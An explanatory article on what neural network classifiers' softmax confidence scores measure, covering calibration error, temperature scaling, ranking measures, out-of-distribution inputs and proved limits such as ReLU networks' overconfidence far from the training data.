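# Neural network confidence scores: their calibration, and whether they measure how strongly a concept has been learned

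## What a confidence score is and what it might measure

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, gives with its answer. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "teapot" with a confidence of 0.94. People can use the score to decide when to rely on something other than the network. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking if its detection network cannot confidently report whether something blocks the road. A hospital could also pass a case to a doctor whenever a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

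Whether 94 out of 100 answers with a score of 0.94 are correct is a separate question from how firmly the network has learned a concept. People often take a 0.94 for "teapot" as a sign that the network has recognised the teapot strongly, or that it has learned well what a teapot is. The score might measure both the chance of being correct and how well the concept has been learned, only one of them, or neither. Following an image through a classifier helps show why.

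### From an image to a confidence

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones before. *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) describes one such classifier, OverFeat, which takes a colour image of 231 by 231 pixels. The first layer slides filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the image and records how well each patch matches each filter, which produces 96 new grids. Four more layers of roughly this kind follow, and then two layers in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer before. The last of these produces 4,096 numbers, called features, each of which is high when some pattern is present in the image and low when it is absent.

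The network learns the patterns during training, without anyone writing them in by hand. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) sets out the usual account of this before examining the evidence for it. On this account, the early layers of an animal classifier respond to colours and textures, the middle layers to fur, eyes and ears, and the final layer to whole animals.

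The last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It multiplies each feature by that class's weight for the feature and adds up the products. OverFeat has 1,000 classes, so it computes 1,000 logits for every image. A logit can be any real number and has no natural unit.

The softmax formula converts the logits into numbers that add up to one. If z_1 to z_K are the logits of K classes, the output for class k is

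p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum turns each into a share of the total. Suppose a small classifier has three classes and gives a photograph the logits 5 for "teapot", 2 for "coffee mug" and 1 for "soap dispenser". The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 158.5. "Teapot" gets 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.94, while the mug gets 0.05 and the dispenser 0.02. The classifier predicts the class with the largest output, "teapot", and its confidence is that output, 0.94.

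Any three numbers put through this formula would look like probabilities. If there is reason to treat the outputs as probabilities, it comes from training, and in particular from the cross-entropy loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a single image, the loss is the negative logarithm of the output for the correct class. If the photograph shows a teapot, the loss is −log 0.94, about 0.07. If it shows the mug, the loss is about 3.07. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers a little at a time to lower the average loss over the training images, of which OverFeat had 1.2 million. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss can also still fall on images that the network already classifies correctly, since raising the output from 0.94 to 0.99 on a real teapot lowers the loss from 0.07 to 0.01.

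There is a good theoretical reason to choose this loss. Guo and colleagues note that the expected cross-entropy, taken over all the images a network could be given, is lowest exactly when the network's outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the image. But training uses a finite set of images and isn't guaranteed to reach this minimum, so we have to measure how close a given network's outputs are to the true probabilities.

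Many of the networks whose confidence researchers have measured are residual networks, or ResNets. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction to that input. This shortcut makes it possible to train very deep networks. The number in a name such as ResNet-110 is the number of layers.

### Calibration

The measurement concerns calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues, who found that modern networks are poorly calibrated, define perfect calibration by the condition

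P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a network is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A network is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is lower.

The idea is much older than deep learning. *LiST* (2026) traces it to Brier's 1950 rule for scoring probabilistic forecasts and to the reliability diagram, which Murphy and Winkler proposed in 1977. A reliability diagram groups predictions with similar confidence (0.9 to 1.0, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on) and plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. The groups are necessary because confidence varies continuously, so hardly any predictions share exactly the same value. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence pushes points below it. The diagram does not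 show how many predictions each point represents, so a large departure from the diagonal may involve three images or three thousand.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and takes the group sizes into account. For n predictions in M groups,

ECE = sum over groups m of (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m, accuracy_m is the fraction of them that are correct and confidence_m is their mean confidence. Ten predictions are enough to show the arithmetic. Six have a mean confidence of 0.95, and four of the six are correct. The other four have a mean confidence of 0.60, and three of them are correct.

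| Group | Share of predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six predictions | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Four predictions | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| All ten | 1.0 | | | | ECE = 0.23 |

The network in this example is overconfident where its confidence is high and underconfident where it is low. ECE counts both gaps as errors, regardless of direction. *LiST* describes a signed version that is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. On the ten predictions it gives 0.17 − 0.06 = 0.11, which is the overall mean confidence of 0.81 minus the overall accuracy of 0.70.

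ECE also depends on how one groups the predictions. Putting all ten predictions into a single group lowers the ECE from 0.23 to 0.11, although no prediction has changed. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses an adaptive version, AdaECE, in which each group holds the same number of predictions, and rates it as more robust. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable unless the grouping is the same.

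*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and have no skill. Suppose 30% of the photographs in a collection contain a dog, and a program answers "no dog" with a confidence of 0.7 for every one. It is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it cannot tell which photographs contain a dog. Conversely, a network that is right on 99 images out of 100 but always gives a confidence of 0.6 has clearly learned its classes, yet it is badly calibrated. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a concept.

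### Temperature scaling

Since miscalibration is a mismatch between two sets of numbers, one can often reduce it without retraining the network. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

With T = 2, the logits 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the outputs become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The classifier still labels the photograph a teapot, but its confidence has dropped from 0.94 to 0.74. A very high temperature would bring all three outputs close to one third, and a temperature near zero would bring the largest output close to 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

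Choosing T requires held-out data, meaning labelled images that were not used in training. Guo and colleagues pick the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these images, while *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* cites studies that got better calibration by minimising ECE directly. A fitted temperature above 1 means that the raw confidences were too high, and *LiST* defines an intrinsically calibrated network as one whose best temperature is exactly 1.

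Temperature scaling lowers the network's confidence in the teapot from 0.94 by a fifth without changing the features, weights or logits. This makes it hard to read the score as the strength with which the network recognised the teapot. A reasonable reply is that the scale was always arbitrary, as it is when a temperature is given in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Perhaps it matters only that images with a stronger teapot in them receive higher scores than images with a weaker one. On that view, the scores should be tested on how they rank the images, which calibration measures do not check.

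### Rankings, altered images and unknown classes

The usual measure of a ranking is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret it as the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind has a higher score than a randomly chosen item of another. Suppose a classifier gives its three correct answers confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and its two wrong answers 0.80 and 0.60. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

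Halving all five confidences would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because it depends only on their order. A score can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones very well and still be a very poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. The AUROC also avoids a problem with accuracy that Hendrycks and Gimpel describe. If 99 images in 100 are of one kind, a detector that always names that kind is 99% accurate even though it can't tell the kinds apart.

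The two kinds of item can be images of classes that the network was trained to recognise and images of something else, instead of right and wrong answers. An image of something else differs from an unusual image of a known class. For a classifier of cats and dogs that learned from sharp daylight photographs, a blurred or night-time picture of a dog is a case of distribution shift, because the input has changed but the classes have not. A picture of a cactus, an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), is an out-of-distribution input, because it belongs to none of the classifier's classes.

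Terms vary somewhat between papers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "distribution shift" for both situations, calling the blurred dog a covariate shift and the cactus a semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) formally states the condition for covariate shift, which is that the mix of images differs between training and test while the probability of each label given the image stays the same. The distinction also reflects what one wants from the classifier, which should give no answer for the cactus. *COOkeD* (2025) counts the blurred dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should label it correctly.

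The difference matters for calibration. A blurred photo of a dog still has a correct label, so we can check whether 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Every available answer is wrong for the cactus, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero, but the larger of two softmax outputs cannot go below 0.5. We can still test how well confidence ranks the images, by checking whether cacti tend to get lower confidence than cats and dogs.

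### Three readings of "concept strength"

"Concept strength" has no standard definition, and researchers use "strength" for quite different quantities. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) reports that researchers commonly call an adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly to make a classifier err, strong if the classifier gives its answer with high confidence. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) represent the image and the concept as vectors in the network's feature space and define concept strength as the cosine of the angle between them. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses strength for the size of a concept vector that the experimenters add to a language model's internal activations. A strength of 1 means that the added vector is as long as a typical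 activation. For an image classifier's confidence, three readings are worth distinguishing.

One is typicality, how good an example of the concept people judge the image to be. In Lake and colleagues' examples, people judge a golden retriever to be a better example of a dog than a hairless Chihuahua, and a goldfish to be a more typical fish than a shark. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, describe such judgements as reflecting graded membership in a category. There is some reason to expect a classifier's scores to follow them. Lake and colleagues note that if the weights for a class store something like a prototype of it, the logit measures how similar the image is to that prototype. But a classifier can be perfectly calibrated even if its scores don't reflect typicality. A hairless Chihuahua is still a dog, so a network that labels both it and the golden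 retriever "dog" with a confidence of 1, and is always right, is perfectly calibrated, although its scores don't show the difference that people report. Testing whether confidence measures typicality therefore requires ratings from people as well as accuracy figures.

Strength can also mean class evidence, which is how strongly the features that the network uses for a class are active on the image. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* gives the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog. A cat-and-dog classifier may respond fully to the features of both animals and still output 0.5 for each, because softmax outputs must sum to 1. Two logits of 8 produce the same output as two logits of 1. The review suggests that if the network could score each animal separately, it might give 0.9 to both. Confidence can therefore be low even when there is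 plenty of evidence, and measuring that evidence requires looking at the logits or the layers below them.

Even there, more than one measure is possible. Canizales and colleagues mention two alternatives to their cosine, which are to project the image's vector onto the concept's or to break the image's vector down into a small number of concepts. The active features also don't have to be the ones a person would name. Räz warns that where people see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Strong class evidence for "aeroplane" would then not mean that the picture looks like a typical aeroplane to people.

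The remaining reading is that the score measures the degree of learning, meaning how well the network has learned the concept as a whole. A small child who has only ever met the family poodle may call it a dog without hesitation but fail to recognise the greyhound next door as one. Hesitation concerns a single encounter, so judging how well the child has learned the concept requires seeing how they respond to many different dogs. Learning theory likewise counts a concept as learned when the learner's rule makes few mistakes on fresh examples. *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?* (2017) applies a demanding form of this test to simple visual concepts such as symmetry and counting, using newly generated examples, some of them entirely outside the range of the training images.

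There may be more to having a concept than classifying new examples accurately. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which for "cat" includes being an animal and usually having four legs and fur. Classification accuracy tests the extension directly and the meaning at best indirectly. It is still the most direct evidence available of how well a network has learned a class, but measuring it takes many images. A confidence score applies to only one image, so it could at most be an indirect sign of that learning. Ratings of dog pictures by thirty volunteers can show whether confidence follows typicality, but testing whether the network would recognise a greyhound requires correctly labelled photographs of greyhounds that it has never processed.

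## What can be proved about softmax confidence

Some limits on what a confidence score can measure can be proved mathematically, without testing a network. The results about the softmax formula apply to every classifier that uses it. The results about training hold only for particular kinds of data, and the result about inputs far from the training images holds only for a particular kind of network.

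### Softmax depends only on differences between logits

Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when the formula divides by the sum. The teapot photograph's logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.94. Lowering each of them by 10 gives −5, −8 and −9, and the confidence is still 0.94, although the logit for "teapot" is now negative. An image with the logits 20, 19 and 1 gets only 0.73, although its top logit is four times the teapot's. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential shows why:

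confidence = 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes j of exp(−(z_top − z_j)))

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. In the last example, the second-highest logit is 1 below the top, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the confidence is 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73.

Confidence also depends on the number of classes. A logit lead of 5 over every other class gives a confidence of 0.99 in a classifier with three classes, but only 0.13 in one with 1,000. With the top class's term in the softmax denominator scaled to 1, the other 999 classes each add e^−5, for a total of 6.7. Equal confidences from two classifiers therefore don't imply equal leads.

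The logit for a class is another possible measure of the evidence for that class, and it retains information about the overall height of the logits, which confidence discards. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, points out that adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class leaves all the softmax outputs unchanged. This shifts all the logits for any one image by the same amount, but the amount differs from image to image. Two networks can therefore give identical confidences on every possible image and still rank the images differently by their "teapot" logits. Both networks have the same cross-entropy loss, because it depends only on the softmax outputs. Which of them training arrives at depends on other things, such as the starting weights and any penalty on large weights. Only experiments can show whether the extra information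 in the logits means anything.

### The probability of the image itself cancels

Bayes' rule leads to the same cancellation from another direction. For a collection of cat and dog pictures, the probability that an image x shows a cat is

P(cat | x) = P(x | cat) P(cat) / (P(x | cat) P(cat) + P(x | dog) P(dog))

P(x | cat) is how often a picture of a cat looks like x, and the denominator is how often any picture in the collection looks like x. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an ordinary picture turns up 9 times in a million among cats and once in a million among dogs. The probability that it shows a cat is 0.9. A strange, smeared picture might turn up 9 times in a trillion among cats and once in a trillion among dogs. Its probability of showing a cat is also 0.9, because being a million times rarer divides the numerator and denominator by the same amount.

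A network whose logits were log(P(x | class) P(class)) would output these probabilities. Both of its logits would be lower by 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, for the smeared picture, but softmax gives the same output when all logits shift by the same amount. So even a classifier that knew the probabilities perfectly could give the same confidence to a typical cat and a very odd one. Its confidence would be lower for odd cats only where they also look more like dogs.

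The photograph of a cat and a dog got 0.5 for each animal, but a picture with hardly a sign of either could get the same outputs. Denœux showed how to tell these cases apart with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that can assign belief to a set of answers as well as to a single answer. A cat-and-dog classifier can then divide its belief among "cat", "dog" and "cat or dog", where the last represents ignorance.

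On this reading, each feature in the last layer is one piece of evidence, with the weight

w_j = β_j φ_j(x) + α_j

where φ_j(x) is the value of feature j on the image, β_j is the weight that the classifier has learned for it, and α_j is the feature's share of the classifier's constant term. A positive w_j is evidence for a cat and a negative one is evidence for a dog. Let w⁺ be the total evidence for a cat and w⁻ the total for a dog. Combining all the pieces by the theory's rule for independent evidence, and then converting the beliefs into probabilities, gives

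P(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w⁺ − w⁻)))

This is exactly the softmax output for two classes. It depends only on the difference between the two totals, whereas the three beliefs depend on both totals separately. Four cases calculated from Denœux's formulas show how much the beliefs can vary while the softmax output stays the same.

| Evidence for cat | Evidence for dog | Softmax output for cat | Belief in "cat" | Belief in "dog" | Belief in "cat or dog" |
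|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |

The lower two rows show that high confidences are ambiguous too. When the evidence is 3 for a cat and 0 for a dog, nothing points to a dog, and the remaining 5% reflects ignorance. When it is 8 and 5, the evidence for a dog (5) is greater than the evidence for a cat in the other image (3).

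Denœux tried the method on records of heart attacks among 462 men in South Africa, using only their age and LDL cholesterol. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a softmax layer applied directly to the inputs. An age above about 50 or an LDL level above about 6.87 counted as evidence of a heart attack. The classifier gives a probability near 0.5 both to a young man with high cholesterol, whose evidence conflicts, and to a man close to both cut-offs, who has hardly any evidence either way. Denœux also tested a rule that assigns a class only when the evidence clearly favours it. The rule left 42.2% of the men unclassified and misclassified 12.0%, compared with 31.4% misclassified when the classifier was applied to everyone. Guessing at random for the unclassified men would have raised the error only to 33.1%, so the classifications the rule left out were mostly little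 better than chance.

The amounts of evidence are partly a matter of convention, however. Training determines the sum of the constants α_j but not how to divide it among the features, and different divisions give different amounts of evidence with the same probabilities. Denœux chose the division that minimizes the squared weights of evidence. Itkina, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Evidential Sparsification of Multimodal Latent Spaces in Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, chose one that puts no belief in a class without direct support. They applied it to a network that generates handwritten digits on request. When they requested an even digit, the network's softmax output still gave noticeable probability to odd ones. Removing every class without direct support left the even digits and one mistake, a 9. The convention evidently reflected something real in that network, although another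 would have given a slightly different result.

In evidential deep learning, a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and the total is meant to show how much evidence there is overall. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) proves that every softmax classifier is a simplified evidential classifier if exp(z_k) is taken as the evidence for class k. The total is then 158.5 for the logits 5, 2 and 1, but 0.007 for −5, −8 and −9, which give the same probabilities. The low total can't be taken as a sign that the network knows little about the second image, because a loss that depends only on the probabilities does nothing to tie the total to the amount of evidence. The paper does not treat the number of classes divided by the total as a standard measure of missing evidence, since this ratio can exceed 1, and for the second set of logits it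 is 417. It also cites a 2024 study by Jürgens and colleagues of networks trained specifically to output evidence, whose uncertainty depended heavily on the training settings and did not necessarily vanish even with unlimited data.

### Why training should produce true probabilities, and when it doesn't

Losses like cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities, are called proper losses, or proper scoring rules. Suppose that 70% of the images with a certain appearance show dogs. A network that outputs q for "dog" on these images has an expected loss of

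−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Suppose 70% of the images with a given appearance belong to the first of two classes, and a network gives that class probability q. The expected cross-entropy loss is 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 0.76 for q = 0.9, and it is lowest at exactly q = 0.7. For images of every other appearance, the loss is also lowest when q equals the true frequency, so a network at this minimum would be perfectly calibrated. Squared error is also proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency.

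But a real network can represent only some functions of the image, and under that restriction the guarantee no longer holds. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single input number x. Half of the examples belong to class 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, where the ranges overlap, the true probability of class 1 is 0.5. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss rises steadily through the overlap to about 0.8 at x = 1. So the best logistic regression is badly calibrated there, even with unlimited data and a proper loss. A constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss because it doesn't separate the classes.

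Calibration is a weaker condition than reaching the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove, for two classes, that a network is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. If only 70% of the images with an output of 0.8 show dogs, replacing every 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the loss. If the outputs already match the frequencies, no replacement can lower it, because the loss is proper. Temperature scaling is one such function, so if some temperature other than 1 lowers the expected loss, the network was not calibrated.

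They also prove an approximate version, which allows only functions that correct similar outputs by similar amounts. It uses the smooth calibration error, which measures how strongly the outputs' errors can correlate with a gradually changing function of the outputs. Unlike ECE, this measure does not jump when a prediction moves slightly and lands in a different group. For squared error, the best allowed function reduces the loss by at least the square of the smooth calibration error.

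This suggests why a deep network might be calibrated even if its outputs are far from the true probabilities. A few extra layers could make any simple correction to the outputs, so a network trained until no easy improvements remain should not need such a correction. Błasiok and colleagues present this step as informal, but they prove calibration for idealised training that minimises the loss plus a penalty on complexity, provided that correcting the outputs adds little complexity. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a calibration guarantee for training with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss.

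The argument holds only if simple corrections can't further lower the loss on new images, but training lowers the loss on the training images. With a huge training set, the two losses are nearly the same. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why some recent image classifiers are well calibrated, while earlier ones, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were not.

### Confidence keeps rising on training images that are already correct

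A large network can often label every training image correctly. Cross-entropy then has no lowest point, because scaling up the last layer's weights and constants always lowers the loss. Doubling them, for example, turns the teapot's logits into 10, 4 and 2. Its confidence rises from 0.94 to 0.997 and its loss falls from 0.07 to 0.003, although the network has learned nothing more about teapots.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation. Gradient descent is the basic training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They assume a linear classifier, a step size that is fixed and small enough, and training data that some linear classifier can separate without errors. After t steps, the weights are then approximately

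w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

where ŵ is a fixed set of weights, the one that separates the classes with the widest margin. The direction of the weights settles down while their length grows forever. The direction alone determines the predicted classes, so the growth in length changes nothing except the confidence. An analogous theorem holds for softmax with any number of classes.

The classifier in this limit will usually still misclassify some new images. The loss on these images grows in proportion to log t, because the logits for the wrong answers grow along with all the others. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, without a penalty on large weights.

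| Passes through the training images | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

Between the first column and the last, the network became better at recognising new images, but its calibration worsened, and the loss computed from its probabilities on those images more than doubled. Its confidence also grew, which in this case correctly indicated better learning, but most of that growth came after the error had almost stopped falling.

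The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stay fixed. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the outputs by a power of that number. In one of its experiments, with step sizes that grew as the loss shrank, the training loss fell below 10^−800 within 9,000 passes, which implies gaps of more than 1,800 between logits. Practical training stops long before this and usually includes a penalty on large weights, which gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. The theorems therefore give the direction in which confidence drifts on a fitted training set, but not the value it will reach.

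A model can be overconfident even when it doesn't fit its training data perfectly. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression is overconfident even if a logistic model generated the data and there are far more examples than parameters. Roughly, weights estimated from a finite sample point in a slightly wrong direction, so the inputs that get the most extreme probabilities are on average less clear-cut than those probabilities imply. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different output function, with its own loss, for which the fitted classifier is underconfident at some probabilities. Overconfidence therefore results from the usual output function and loss, not from fitting probabilities as such.

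### A calibrated average can hide large errors

The program that answered "no dog" with a confidence of 0.7 for every photograph was perfectly calibrated, although it had learned only how common dogs are. Calibration compares a confidence score with the average outcome across all cases given that score, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

The cancellation can also happen inside a classifier that has learned a good deal. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer test that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the average is still 0.6, but the score is wrong for every person.

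Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a formula that separates this error from miscalibration. It needs three quantities for each image: the confidence S, the average frequency C with which images of that confidence are correct, and the true probability Q for the image itself. For any proper loss,

expected excess loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss measures the distance between S and C, and the grouping loss measures the distance between C and Q. The irreducible loss comes from randomness in the labels that no classifier could remove. For squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among images with the same confidence.

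The program that always answers "no dog" has zero calibration loss, but its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If every picture shows clearly whether it contains a dog, the irreducible loss is also zero, so the whole 0.21 is grouping loss. In the cancer example, each person's true risk differs from the score by 0.4, so the grouping loss is 0.4², or 0.16.

A classifier can be calibrated and highly accurate and still give scores that differ from the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. Among the inputs that receive each score, the true probabilities vary widely but stay on the same side of 0.5 as the score. The classifier is calibrated and no classifier could be more accurate, yet its score differs from the true probability on every input.

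Temperature scaling and similar corrections can't fix the problem. They map each confidence to a new one, so two images with the same confidence before the correction also have the same confidence after it. Separating them requires using the image or the features inside the network.

Measuring the grouping loss is difficult because the true probability for a single image is unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They group images with similar confidence, then split each group into regions with a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They then use separate images to check whether the network is right equally often in each region. If it is right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the true probabilities behind a shared confidence of 0.7 vary at least that much. They also correct for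 chance differences between small regions and real differences in confidence within a group, both of which would inflate the estimate.

They applied this to 15 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet test photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, remained strongly overconfident on one group of these images and underconfident on another, even after recalibration had corrected its confidence on average. The groups seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the kind of rendition. The result on ordinary photographs is reassuring but not conclusive, since a lower bound near zero can also mean that the tree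 split the images in a way that did not reveal the grouping loss.

Hidden variation leads to bad decisions only when the true probabilities fall on both sides of the decision cutoff. If a doctor treats everyone with a risk above 0.5, a score of 0.7 leads to the right decision for patients with true risks of 0.6 and 0.8, but if the score covers risks of 0.4 and 1.0, the doctor wrongly treats the patients at 0.4. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves a lower bound on the resulting loss. The bound is zero until the variance of the true probabilities passes a threshold, then rises in proportion to the excess.

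### Full confidence far from the training data

The results so far don't show what happens on inputs unlike anything in the training set. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about such inputs for networks that use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem allows convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling, so it covers standard ResNets.

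Multiplying every number in an input x by a growing factor α moves the input away from the origin along a straight ray. The theorem states that for almost every x, the confidence in some class approaches 1 as α goes to infinity. This requires one condition, explained below, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

The proof has three steps.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within a region each unit is either always on or always off, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k.
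2. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A ray that has left a region can therefore never return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region the logits along the ray are α(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns an ever larger lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

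The condition is that no two classes have the same v_k in any region, because otherwise their logits could rise together and share the probability. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two different classes tie. With two classes and a lead that grows by 1 for each unit of α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Temperature scaling only slows this increase. Dividing the logits by 2, for example, doubles the α needed to reach the same confidence.

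Other classifiers behave in the opposite way. A radial basis function network compares the input with each training example x_l and computes its logits as

z_k(x) = sum over l of α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

where the α_kl are learned weights and γ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every exponential is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculate how far is far enough. With ten classes, γ = 1 and learned weights that differ between any two classes by at most 100 in total, every output lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training example is 2.7 units away. Low confidence on strange inputs is therefore possible for a softmax classifier, and the problem comes from the way ReLU networks extend their logits beyond the data.

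Hein and colleagues tested how far inputs must be scaled in practice by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They trained one network on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They repeated the test on networks trained with their own method, ACET, which adds noise images to the training set, searches around each one for the variant with the highest confidence, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes for that variant.

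| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3.0 × 10^15 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Over 95% confidence after returning to the valid range, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Over 95% confidence after returning to the valid range, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a factor of 8.1 was typically enough to make the network nearly certain. ACET moved the point of near-certainty much further out on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not eliminate it, as the theorem predicts.

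The theorem concerns an unbounded input space, so it implies nothing directly about valid images, whose pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a photograph by 8.1 usually pushes some values above that range. The lower half of the table shows results with every value above 1 set back to 1. At a factor of 8.1, this changes about 88% of the values and leaves a mostly white image with scattered specks. The ordinary networks still gave confidence scores above 95% on almost all of these images. However, this is an experimental result for one unusual family of images, and the same networks' average confidence on photographs from other datasets was well below 1.

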